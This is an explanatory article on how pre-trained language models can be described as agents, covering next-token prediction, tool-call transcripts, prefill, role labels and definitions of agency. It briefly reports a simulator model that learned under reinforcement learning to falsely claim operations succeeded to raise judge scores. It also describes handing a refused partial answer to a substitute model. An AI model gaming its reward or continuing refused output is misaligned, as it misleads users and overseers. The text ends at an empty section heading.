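# Pre-trained language models as agents: prompts, tokens and the evidence in other agents' text

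## What does a pre-trained language model do, and what is an agent?

A pre-trained language model is a computer program that developers have fitted to a very large body of writing so that it predicts how a text will continue, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as models of this kind, and further training turns them into assistants. In robotics and machine learning, an agent is commonly understood as something that acts on its surroundings, observes the result, and uses it to choose its next action. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that nobody trains a language model to act in any environment, or to reach any goal beyond predicting the next word. Yet Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, a report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, called pre-trained models agents outright. Understanding that claim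 requires a little machine learning and a little of the theory of causation.

### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model narrowly, as a model that takes the words so far and gives a probability to each word that could come next. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, with almost nothing for "of" or "wasn't".

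Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which could be one token but more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing". English tokens mostly coincide with words because models are trained on so much English, whereas Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000.

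Write x_1, x_2 and so on for the tokens of a text in order. The model computes

P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

which reads: the probability of the token in place t, given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these numbers along a text gives the probability of the whole stretch. If "all" has probability 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and "the" has 0.77 once "all" is in place, then the continuation "all the" has 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A next-token predictor therefore also assigns a probability to every possible text.

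Pre-training makes these predictions good. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter and learns the right letter after each miss. In pre-training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside its neural network) to make the actual next token a little more likely next time. The penalty for each guess is the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.82 if the next token is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". Training lowers the average penalty over the whole collection of text. This average is smallest when the model gives each token exactly the probability with which it occurs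 in that context, so log-loss favours an accurate spread of probabilities over a single confident guess.

Nobody has to label the training data, because the text itself supplies the correct next word, so developers can use as much text as they can collect. Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model also picks up a good deal of knowledge by learning to predict text. It needs some arithmetic to give high probability to the right word after "The square root of 4 is", and some literary history to do the same after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is".

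Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is the average of −log P over those tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. In the example, it falls from about 1.75 bits to about 1.02 bits when "all" is added to the phrase.

A program that can predict text can also write it, usually by sampling. The program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with a probability of 44% is picked about 44 times in a hundred. It adds that token to the context, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats this until the model produces a marker for the end of the response. A prompt is the text that a user types, and it forms the beginning of the context. If a user types a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*,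 followed by "A:", then "Charles" becomes a probable next token, because the web contains many questions followed by their answers. Once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" becomes even more probable. From the second generated token onward, the context contains the model's own output as well as the prompt, and the model performs the same calculation on both.

### From text predictor to assistant

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, does nothing but continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

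That later training goes by the name of post-training, and developers usually combine three methods.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** carries on with next-token training, now on worked examples of a request and a good response. Only the tokens of the response count toward the loss.
- **Preference optimisation** starts from comparisons, in which people or other models say which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Training then makes the preferred response more probable and the other one less so.
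- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own responses, which a program scores, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Training raises the probability of whatever scored well.

Preference methods and reinforcement learning overlap. The best-known preference method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the comparisons to train a scoring model, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce text that scores highly.

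Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers released the data and code for every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then applied all three methods. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. But the balance is shifting, as Lambert reports that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing that goes into the leading models.

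### The agent loop

Someone standing under a cold shower turns the tap toward hot, waits, feels the water and turns the tap again. Turning the tap is an action. The warmth on the skin is an observation. The tap, the pipes and the boiler together make up the environment, which receives the actions and returns the observations. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in the light of everything that has happened so far, and in a shower the history matters, because hot water arrives late and a person who forgets the last turn of the tap will turn it too far. With a for actions and o for observations, the policy is

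P(a_{t+1} | a_1, o_1, …, a_t, o_t).

This definition is so broad that a thermostat meets it. Andreas uses a narrower one, the belief-desire-intention model from philosophy, in which an agent has beliefs about the state of the world and desires about its future. The agent forms intentions from the two, acts on them, and updates its beliefs from what it then observes. It is much less clear that a thermostat has beliefs, desires or intentions, so calling something an agent means little unless we know which definition is being used.

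The software industry uses "agent" even more narrowly, to mean a language model that can call other programs, such as a search engine or a calendar. Jurafsky and Martin describe one common design, ReAct, in which the model writes some reasoning and then a search command, a separate program runs the search, and the result goes into the context for the next round. In their example, the model has to find out which device besides the Apple Remote can control a certain media program. Its second search fails, so it tries a more specific name and then answers "keyboard function keys". The model is still predicting tokens, some of which form commands. The claim by Ortega and colleagues is more surprising because it covers a base model with no tools.

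### Hidden information

The person in the shower cannot see the boiler or know that somebody downstairs has started to fill a bath. Like this person, most agents cannot observe some of the facts that affect what they do observe. A reader, too, has to work out from the words what the author knew and intended but did not state. Ortega and colleagues write θ (theta) for all such hidden information, including the author's intention and emotional state.

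Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for working it out. Suppose that one in five people who post about chest pain on a health forum is a doctor, and that half of the doctors' posts contain the word "infarct", against one in twenty of everybody else's. Take a hundred posts. Doctors wrote twenty of them, ten with the word; other people wrote eighty, four with the word. A reader who comes across "infarct" is looking at one of those fourteen posts, and ten of the fourteen are by doctors, so the probability that the author is a doctor has gone from 20% to about 71%. In symbols,

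P(θ | x) ∝ P(x | θ) P(θ),

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the new belief is the old belief times the probability of the words under each hypothesis, rescaled so that the total is one.

The update changes what the reader should expect next. If doctors go on to name a dose in 60% of their posts and other people do so in 10%, the word "infarct" raises the chance of a dose from 20% to about 46%. This prediction is an average over the possible authors, weighted by how probable each now is. A language model has no explicit list of authors and hypotheses, and Ortega and colleagues remark that nobody knows what shape θ has in practice. Developers train the model directly to predict the next token. But when hidden causes like these lie behind the text, the best possible prediction is the one a Bayesian reader would make, so a well-trained model should come close to the same numbers.

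### Seeing a needle fall and pushing it down

So far every word has counted as evidence about whoever produced it. That is safe only when the word was produced in the usual way. The standard illustration is a barometer. A drop in air pressure makes the needle fall and soon afterwards brings a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes this case from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and describes air pressure as a confounding factor, a common cause of two things, neither of which causes the other. Someone who sees the needle fall therefore has good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger gives no such reason, because setting the barometer does nothing to the weather (Waldmann and Hagmayer, *Seeing Versus Doing*, 2005).

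Conditioning on an event means treating it as evidence about both its causes and its effects. An intervention sets an event from outside its usual causes, so the event is evidence only about its effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(x). For example, if someone pushes a barometer's needle down, a neighbour may read it and take an umbrella, but the needle's position is not evidence about the air pressure. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an intervention erases every arrow that points into the variable it sets.

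A worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* shows how much this can matter. A woman has a potassium deficiency on one day in five, but can't tell when. She eats a banana with probability 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on other days, and her probability of getting a migraine is also 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on others. An onlooker who sees her eat a banana should raise the probability of the deficiency from 0.2 to about 0.69, and with it the probability of a migraine to about 0.65. If someone intervenes to make her eat the banana, the probability of the deficiency stays at 0.2 and that of a migraine at 0.26, the same as if someone had intervened to keep bananas away from her.

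A record of past bananas and migraines isn't enough to determine which calculation to use. Two things can go together because one causes the other or because something else causes both, and predicting the result of an intervention requires knowing which. People seem to be rather good at this. In one experiment, Waldmann and Hagmayer taught participants about a substance in animals' blood that raises the levels of two others, and showed them only observational data. Across four such studies, participants made different predictions when someone had merely observed a level than when someone had set it, although they had never watched anyone set one.

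### One formula for reading and writing

Suppose somebody records an expert driver for a year and uses the recordings to build a model of what the driver does next, given everything the driver has done and seen so far. A passenger could use the model to predict the next turn. Somebody else could put the model in charge of the car by sampling an action from the same probabilities and carrying it out. Ortega and colleagues begin from the fact that the same mathematical expression is used both to predict an expert's next action and to choose one's own.

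A language model uses the same distribution, P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), both to predict text and to produce it. During pre-training, the distribution is a forecast of a word that somebody else has already written. During generation, the model picks its next word from this distribution, and that word joins the context for all later predictions. A word written by a human is evidence about what its author knew. A word that the model has drawn at random from its own forecast looks the same on the page, but Ortega and colleagues argue that it is the model's own action, and that a model which treats it as evidence will draw unsupported conclusions.

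## How can writing text be described as acting in an environment?

Ortega and colleagues propose that in language modelling, actions and observations are both tokens. They describe the web as full of other agents' actions, mostly those of people, though by 2021 machines such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had begun to add to them. A pre-trained model acts by continuing a text. Its environment is an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) through which people can prompt it.

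In their four-word example, a person enters the first word through the API and the model generates the second. The person then forces in a third word, and the model has to predict the fourth. The person's words are observations for the model because they came from outside, and the words it generates are its actions. So when the model predicts the fourth word, the warning from Ortega and colleagues against taking one's own words as evidence applies only to the second word.

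### The loop in symbols

The history h_t = (x_1, …, x_t) is everything in the context so far, and the model's policy π(x_{t+1} | h_t) is its next-token distribution. On the model's move, a program draws a token a from this distribution and appends it to the history, giving (h_t, a). On the environment's move, the environment appends one or more tokens o, giving (h_t, o). The description must also label each position as an action or an observation, since the tokens themselves don't include this label.

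An environment usually has an inside as well. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write its move as

(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) ~ P_E(· | s_t, a_t),

where s is the environment's internal state and ~ means "drawn from". The observation may reveal little of that state. If an agent deletes a file, the computer may print nothing at all, and the change shows only when the agent later tries to read the file. When the environment is a person at a keyboard, s includes whatever that person knows and wants, which is the hidden information θ again.

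Researchers who train tool-using models mostly treat each turn as one action. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a whole run as (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_T, a_T), where o_0 is the task prompt, each a is a complete output such as a tool call or a final answer, and each later o is what the environment returned. Each item is a string of tokens, so a turn-level action is a sequence of token-level actions, and its probability is the product of their probabilities.

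### A transcript with a tool call

OpenAI's gpt-oss models read and write a text format called Harmony. OpenAI's guide to the format (2025) gives the example of a question about the weather in San Francisco. Special tokens mark where each message starts and stops and which role it belongs to, but the model processes all the messages as one string.

| Stretch of the string | Who writes it | Label |
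|---|---|---|
| Instructions, including the date, a request for a friendly tone and a list of weather functions | The developer, partly in wording that OpenAI prescribes | Observation |
| The question about San Francisco | The user | Observation |
| A marker that opens a message, and the word "assistant" | The calling program | Observation |
| A note that the weather function is needed, and a marker that closes the message | The model | Action |
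| The opening marker and "assistant" again, then a request to the weather function, then a token that means "call" | The model | Action |
| The result: sunny, 20 degrees | The weather software, with the calling program adding the markers | Observation |
| The opening marker and "assistant" once more | The calling program | Observation |
| The answer to the user, and a token that means "finished" | The model | Action |

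The opening marker and the word "assistant" occur three times. The calling program writes them twice, and the model writes them once, to begin its second message. The tokens are identical each time, so nobody could work out the label from them alone.

The model's output has no effect outside the string until the model produces the "call" token. The calling program then stops generating, runs the weather function and puts the result into the string.

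### Inside a turn, nothing comes back

During the model's turn, the environment only appends each token to the history, so the next state is always the old state plus one token. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this a deterministic transition. In *CAPO* (2026), which describes another training method for agents, the environment advances once per complete action rather than once per token. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which the command "go south" has no effect on the game until the model writes the token that ends its output. The game then replies that the player is in front of a garden.

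A model gains no outside information during its turn. It may write several thousand tokens of reasoning and work out a great deal from what it has already read, as a person can think with their eyes closed, but it cannot find out the current temperature in San Francisco that way. If a temperature appears in the text before the weather function has run, that number is the model's own prediction.

The length of a model's turn depends partly on the interface. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its Claude API, describes settings that let a caller limit the number of tokens or name a piece of text at which generation must stop. In the four-word example, the turn lasts one word.

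Reinforcement learning researchers have not settled whether to treat each token or each turn as an action. *Let It Flow* (2025) objects to token-level actions because the vast majority of tokens have no external effect, and instead groups tokens into chunks that end when something happens outside the model. Li and colleagues raise a more technical objection about the critic in their training method, a second model that estimates from the transcript so far how much reward is still to come. Within a response the transcript grows one token at a time, but between responses it grows by a whole block of text from the environment. Having to fit both kinds of step pulls the critic toward an average and makes its estimates less accurate. Li and colleagues trained small models on a simulated web shop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found that training went better when the whole response counted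 as one action.

The question Ortega and colleagues study requires counting each token as an action, because a model receives its own earlier actions as input well before its turn ends. Counting a whole turn as one action hides this, although it better shows when new evidence can arrive.

### Three interfaces

People reach language models through roughly three kinds of interface, and these differ in how much the text reveals about who wrote it.

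| Interface | The caller's side writes | The model writes | What marks the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain completion | Any text at all | A continuation | Nothing |
| Chat with role markers | Instructions and all earlier messages, as sent | The next assistant message | Role markers, which the caller fills in for everything already written |
| Loop with tools | The same, plus the results of tools | Reasoning, tool calls and answers | Role markers, in some formats with a separate role for tools |

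In **plain completion**, a caller sends a string and the model returns a continuation. The caller can then edit or add to the text and send it again, and nothing in it marks where the caller's writing ends and the model's begins. Ortega and colleagues point out that a predictor that takes the entire past as its input treats actions and observations alike, as symbols. They add that in a dialogue nobody can tell in advance which party will produce which part. A base model given the first half of an interview will write the interviewer's next question as well as the reply, unless the caller stops it. The same question can therefore be an observation in one run, if the caller supplies it, and an action in another, if the model writes it.

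Chat formats restore some of the lost information. OpenAI's Harmony format has five roles, in descending order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. But a role doesn't always identify the author. Codex, OpenAI's coding program, adds its own message under the user role before the person's first request, giving the working directory and the type of command shell (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Anthropic has API callers return tool results inside a user message, so the user role covers both a person's request and a program's output.

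The "assistant" label is looser still. When a developer supplies the earlier turns of a conversation, the label marks text that fills the model's turn, whoever wrote it. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude and that they may use "synthetic assistant messages". A developer can, for example, write a polite greeting, attribute it to the model and continue the conversation from there.

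A prefill goes further by putting the caller's words into the model's own answer. The caller ends the request with an unfinished assistant message, and the model continues from the last character. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for the Greek name for the Sun and offers three lettered options, and the caller supplies the start of the answer up to an opening bracket, so the next token almost has to be a letter. The supplied words are observations because the caller wrote them, but they are marked as actions, and no boundary separates them from the model's own text. The labels are therefore wrong, which is worse than having none if the model relies on them. Whether models can notice this is an empirical question.

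Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, from 2025, recommended prefilling for skipping preambles, enforcing formats and keeping a role-play character consistent. The API now returns an error when a caller tries to prefill a model that does not support it. However, if one model starts an answer and then refuses, the caller can in some cases pass the partial text to a substitute model. The substitute then continues text that a different language model wrote, even if it otherwise accepts no prefill.

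The providers check where reasoning text came from. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes a signature field, returned with Claude's encrypted reasoning, that lets the service later verify that Claude generated it. For certain accounts, Anthropic also rejects requests if the text before a reasoning block has been altered. These server checks on callers keep some false labels out of the context, but the model still receives even accurate labels only as tokens.

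In **tool loops**, software adds text alongside the user and the model. A single user request in Codex can lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. The labels are probably most reliable here, because one program keeps the transcript and isn't designed to falsify it. But they record only that a tool returned the text, which anyone could have written if the tool fetched a web page.

### Where the agent ends

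Treating the model as the agent, as this section has done so far, is a slight simplification. A model's weights (the parameters fitted during training) turn a context into probabilities, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, picks the token. Callers can often adjust how the sampler does this, usually by setting the temperature, T. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5 it squares them, so the four probabilities in the "So long and thanks for" example go from 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 to about 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely word, "all", approaches one.

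Changing the sampling settings changes the policy without changing the model's weights. Tokens are drawn from exactly the distribution the model predicts only when the temperature is 1 and no other adjustments are made. If an agent is whatever has the policy, then the sampler is part of the agent.

Other people draw the boundary between agent and environment much further out. Bolin uses "agent" for Codex, the program that surrounds the model and queries it. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) count a language model as one component of an agent, along with a working memory, a long-term memory and a decision-making procedure. Their agents take external actions, which affect the environment, and internal actions, which read or change the agent's own memory.

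Whether a piece of text counts as an observation depends on where we draw the line between the agent and its environment. Suppose a program finds a note that the model wrote last week and adds it to today's context. In the scheme of Sumers and colleagues, fetching the note is an internal action, because the agent is consulting its own memory. If the agent is only the model behind an API, the note is an observation, because it came in through the API, even though the same weights produced it. Either choice is reasonable, but "the agent's own words" refers to different text under each, so anyone who makes a claim about those words has to say which definition of the agent they are using.

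Using a model does not change its weights, and by default nothing else carries over from one request to the next. Anthropic calls its API stateless, meaning that the caller sends the full conversation every time, although Anthropic also offers threads stored on its servers. According to Bolin, Codex also resends everything, partly because some customers do not want their data stored. The record of what an agent has done is therefore normally text that the environment keeps and sends back to the model.

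The environment can also edit that text. OpenAI instructs developers to delete the model's earlier reasoning once it has given a final answer, though not in the middle of a series of tool calls, and to replace the "finished" token with an ordinary closing marker. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the program swaps it for a shorter list of items that represents it. In an early version this was a summary that the model itself had written on request. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training agents, builds such editing into its definitions by letting the environment construct the next context instead of only adding to the old one. In symbols,

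h_{t+1} = U(h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}),

where U is whatever procedure assembles the new context, and plain appending is one possible U. The formula P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) still describes the calculation correctly. But x_1, …, x_{t−1} may no longer be what took place.

### An agent without a reward

Readers who know reinforcement learning will expect a reward, but Ortega and colleagues mention neither a reward nor a goal for the language model in their remark. In *CAPO*, the environment returns a reward along with each observation. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the last token of the whole run receives a reward and every earlier token gets zero.

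They leave out the reward on purpose. They find sequence models attractive partly because one might build very general agents from recorded demonstrations, without the effort of maximising a reward. A good action is then one that an expert would have taken.

This description uses a notion of an agent broad enough to include a thermostat, and it cannot settle whether a language model has beliefs or aims. It does distinguish the tokens that came from the model from those that did not. The standard account, which treats a language model as a distribution over strings, lacks this distinction because a string does not record which of its tokens came from the model.

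### Language models that play the environment

If actions and observations are both tokens, a next-token predictor ought to be able to produce either. Two projects from 2026 tested this directly.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained two models to play the environment. An ordinary tool transcript has commands in the assistant turns and their results in the other turns. The team swapped these roles, so that the user turns held the agent's actions and the assistant turns held the environment's responses, such as terminal output, a page of search results or a phone screen in text form. They began with next-token prediction, which on this material amounts to learning p(o_{t+1} | o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_t), and then added supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They had more than ten million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment. Many tools do little more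 than repeat the request, so the team counted only 5% of the tokens in such echoes toward the loss but kept all of them in the context.

In the test, GPT-5.2 compared predicted responses with real ones at 2,170 moments from runs in real environments. The larger of the two models scored 58.7 out of 100, and the model it started from scored 54.7. GPT-5.4, which had no known special training for the task, scored 58.3, so general-purpose models can evidently already simulate the environment about as well. None of the models does so very faithfully. They are weakest at search, where the best score was 37.8, because simulating a search engine requires knowledge of what is on the web.

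The simulator was useful for practice even though it was imperfect. Training against it raised a smaller Qwen model's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval, a test of everyday computer tasks, and from 47.9 to 55.0 on a similar test. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. Reinforcement learning also led the simulator to add claims to its output that the operation had completed successfully, because these raised its marks from the judging model. The team tied a tenth of the reward to executable checks, partly to discourage this.

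Long and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether one agent can serve as the environment for another. They had an agent solve household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, while a language model made up the game's replies. As a stricter test, they then replayed the agent's commands in the real game. When the simulator worked from a prompt alone, the agent succeeded in 97% of tasks in the simulation and 3% on replay. When it played the real game from the start, it succeeded in 93%. They also built a simulator that consults notes compiled from 40 recorded games and keeps an explicit list of what is currently true. With this simulator, the agent succeeded in 88% of tasks in the simulation and 85% on replay.

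In one case, the agent typed a "put" command that ALFWorld does not support. The real game would have done nothing, but the prompted simulator replied that a tissue box was now in its new place. Its later replies were all consistent with that one, so the agent finished its task in a room that existed only in the simulator's text. Every label in the agent's transcript was correct, because the false report did come from outside the agent. But it came from another next-token predictor, which had kept building on its own earlier sentence.

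## Is the agent the model or the character it writes?

A language model and its sampler together have a policy, so they count as an agent in the broad sense that includes a thermostat. If the model is writing as a ship's captain who wants to reach port before a storm, the captain has a goal and makes plans, but disappears when the prompt changes. Deciding whether the model or the captain is the agent requires a narrower definition of agency, and two groups based mainly at DeepMind have each proposed one.

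### Acting differently when actions have other effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call something an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to make a profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

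Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of cheese and going left gives it 30%. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these numbers swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will start going left. A further check tests whether the mouse changes its behaviour for the sake of the cheese. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, moving the cheese should not change what it chooses.

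An installed thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which is frozen and would need retraining to respond to a change in what its actions do. They also accept that the verdict depends on which variables the causal diagram includes.

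### When a goal explains more than a mechanism

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, work from a record of behaviour alone. A device explanation maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent explanation names something the system is trying to achieve and works out the outputs from that. Let M_d and M_g be the probabilities that the device explanations and the agent explanations, taken together, give to the behaviour. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

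P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to their last move and the cell in front of them, while the agents headed for a balloon and sometimes made mistakes. They scored each explanation by log loss, which is also used to train language models. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the loss was 18.0 for the device explanation and 37.5 for the agent explanation, which makes the device explanation more than 200 million times as probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the losses were 18.2 and 11.3, and the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable.

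In another run, the triangle started toward one balloon and then turned toward another. At first, the device explanation had the lower penalty, 64.5 against 92.1 for the agent explanation. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent explanation's penalty fell to 30.3.

Orseau and colleagues hold that any physical system can be described either as reacting to its inputs or as pursuing a goal, so the result is a matter of degree and depends on what the observer already knows. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, is a clearer case of an agent. It only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues object that a test based only on what a system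 actually does could also classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The go network is also an agent by Orseau and colleagues' test but, once frozen, probably not by Kenton and colleagues'.

### The tests applied to language models

Neither group tested a language model, so applying their definitions takes some interpretation.

| | Does its policy change when its actions have other effects? | Does a goal explain its behaviour better? |
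|---|---|---|
| Base model | No, unless the prediction counts as the action and the log-loss as its effect | No single goal fits everything it writes |
| Base model writing a character | The character's often does, when the prompt describes the new effects | Usually, if the character has a goal, and for as long as the scene lasts |
| Model after reinforcement learning | The training process adapts, but the frozen weights in general do not | Probably, on tasks like those in its training |

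If the word "please" began to offend people, a **base model** would go on writing it. Repeating the pre-training on the same texts would not help, because pre-training doesn't measure how people react to the model's own words. Pre-training on newer texts would produce a different model, but only because people had changed how they write. Those people would have done the adapting, much as the designers do in the case of the thermostat. The conclusion changes if the diagram contains only the prediction and its penalty, since a different scoring rule would lead to different predictions. In that sense pre-training is an agent that aims at low log-loss, but not at any effect of the model's text.

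"It wants to predict text" explains a base model less well than "it wants to win" explains the go network. A system that wanted its predictions to succeed would write text that is easy to predict, such as one word over and over. But at a temperature of 1, a base model mostly writes text about as varied as people's. The device explanation, "it draws tokens from a forecast of human writing", predicts this variety better.

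The verdict is different for the captain. If somebody adds to the prompt that the harbour is closed, a competent model will have the captain head for another port. The captain has then adapted, provided that we treat the prompt as the captain's world and not just as another input to the model, but the model has not, because it still maps contexts to probabilities exactly as before. The wish to reach port also explains the captain's behaviour more briefly than a table of reactions could. If the captain changes their mind halfway through the voyage, that need not count against the agent explanation, just as the triangle's change of balloon did not.

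A model trained by reinforcement learning resembles the go network, but it can also respond to new effects that it reads about in its context. For example, a tool-using model whose search fails may try a different query. This is either a change of policy or one fixed policy reacting to a new observation, depending on how one draws the diagram.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, come close to running the second test on such a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. Assuming that the model chooses each move for the value of the square it leads to, they estimated those values from the model's own moves and used them to predict moves they had held back. With four possible moves, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The estimated values correctly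 predicted 29% of the moves when the model had to answer at once, and 45% when it could reason first. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

This result gives weak support to explanation by goals, but the problem may be the estimated values. At about 77% of the points that Okcu and colleagues checked during the reasoning, the model favoured a move that an optimal planner would also have allowed. The goal set by the prompt may therefore describe the model better than the values estimated from its moves. Okcu and colleagues did not fit a device explanation for comparison, so their results don't settle whether the model is an agent in the sense of Orseau and colleagues.

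### Agents in the text

Engineers mostly keep to the thin sense, in which anything with a policy is an agent. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automating research in cosmology, gives an agent's choice of action as

a_t ~ π(· | G, T, C_{t−1}),

where G is a high-level goal, T the available tools and C_{t−1} the context so far. The goal is one of the inputs, so the same policy can serve whatever goal somebody supplies. The thin sense is enough for the proposal by Ortega and colleagues, but it asks for less than even the "weak notion of agency" that Wooldridge and Jennings set out in 1995. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), that notion includes taking the initiative toward goals. A base model waits for a prompt.

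Andreas treats the people who write the text as the agents. A model infers something about the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote the context, and these inferences shape its continuation. He denies that the model as a whole is an agent of this kind. When he trained a small model on an invented encyclopaedia whose authors disagreed about the facts, it wrote articles that contradicted one another, so there was no coherent set of beliefs to attribute to the model itself. He also points out that a person has beliefs before writing, while a model takes on a speaker's beliefs as it writes. If it happens to write that rutabagas are sentient, it then has to predict what else a person who believes that would say.

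The best-known name for this picture comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, who calls the model a simulator and the things in its text simulacra. Only some simulacra are agents. The laws of physics govern how both a person and a falling stone change from one moment to the next, but they don't have the person's aims. Similarly, a base model run in a loop continues whatever the prompt describes.

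In most reinforcement learning, the policy and the agent we see acting are the same thing. According to janus, they are different things in GPT, because the network would just as readily write a character with the opposite aims, or have the character fail for the sake of the story. Training rewards accurate prediction, even if that means predicting that the character makes a mistake. janus generalises this into the "prediction orthogonality thesis": a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of its own ability.

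One rival view is that a single agent plays all these roles. The writer Gwern has said that anyone who uses GPT for long enough starts to think of it as an agent that cares only about roleplaying. janus replies that such an agent should try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down, since all of these would help it predict. Pre-training gives a model no incentive to do any of this, because it never scores the consequences of text the model generates. There is then no evidence for an extra agent behind the roles. This seems right for base models, but the argument depends entirely on how pre-training works.

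### A character that the model has not settled on

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) want a way to describe chatbots with ordinary words such as "believes" without taking those words literally. They suggest that a chatbot plays a character. They add that this is more like improvised theatre than a scripted play, because the model has not chosen one character in advance.

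They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A player who had really thought of an object at the start would name the same one both times. A chatbot could commit to an object by first writing it down in notes that the user doesn't see, as models that reason before answering can do.

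Shanahan and colleagues call the set of characters that still fit the text a superposition, meaning a probability distribution over characters. A Bayesian reader averages over possible authors in the same way. Suppose a model is answering in a game of twenty questions, and sixteen objects fit its earlier answers equally well. If half of them float, the model will answer "yes" to "Does it float?" half the time, and either answer leaves eight objects. The answer is drawn at random, but it then narrows the possibilities as if it were a fact. This does no harm in the game, because the model never chose an object that its answer could misdescribe. When a chatbot playing a doctor makes a remark about a patient, the remark narrows the possibilities in the same way, but it can be wrong about a real person.

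On Shanahan and colleagues' account, a chatbot "acts, but it doesn't act for itself", and the simulator underneath (the base model, the sampling loop and the user interface) has no agency at all. They admit that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the chatbot can send email, since a threat made by a character still reaches its recipient.

### Does a predictor simulate?

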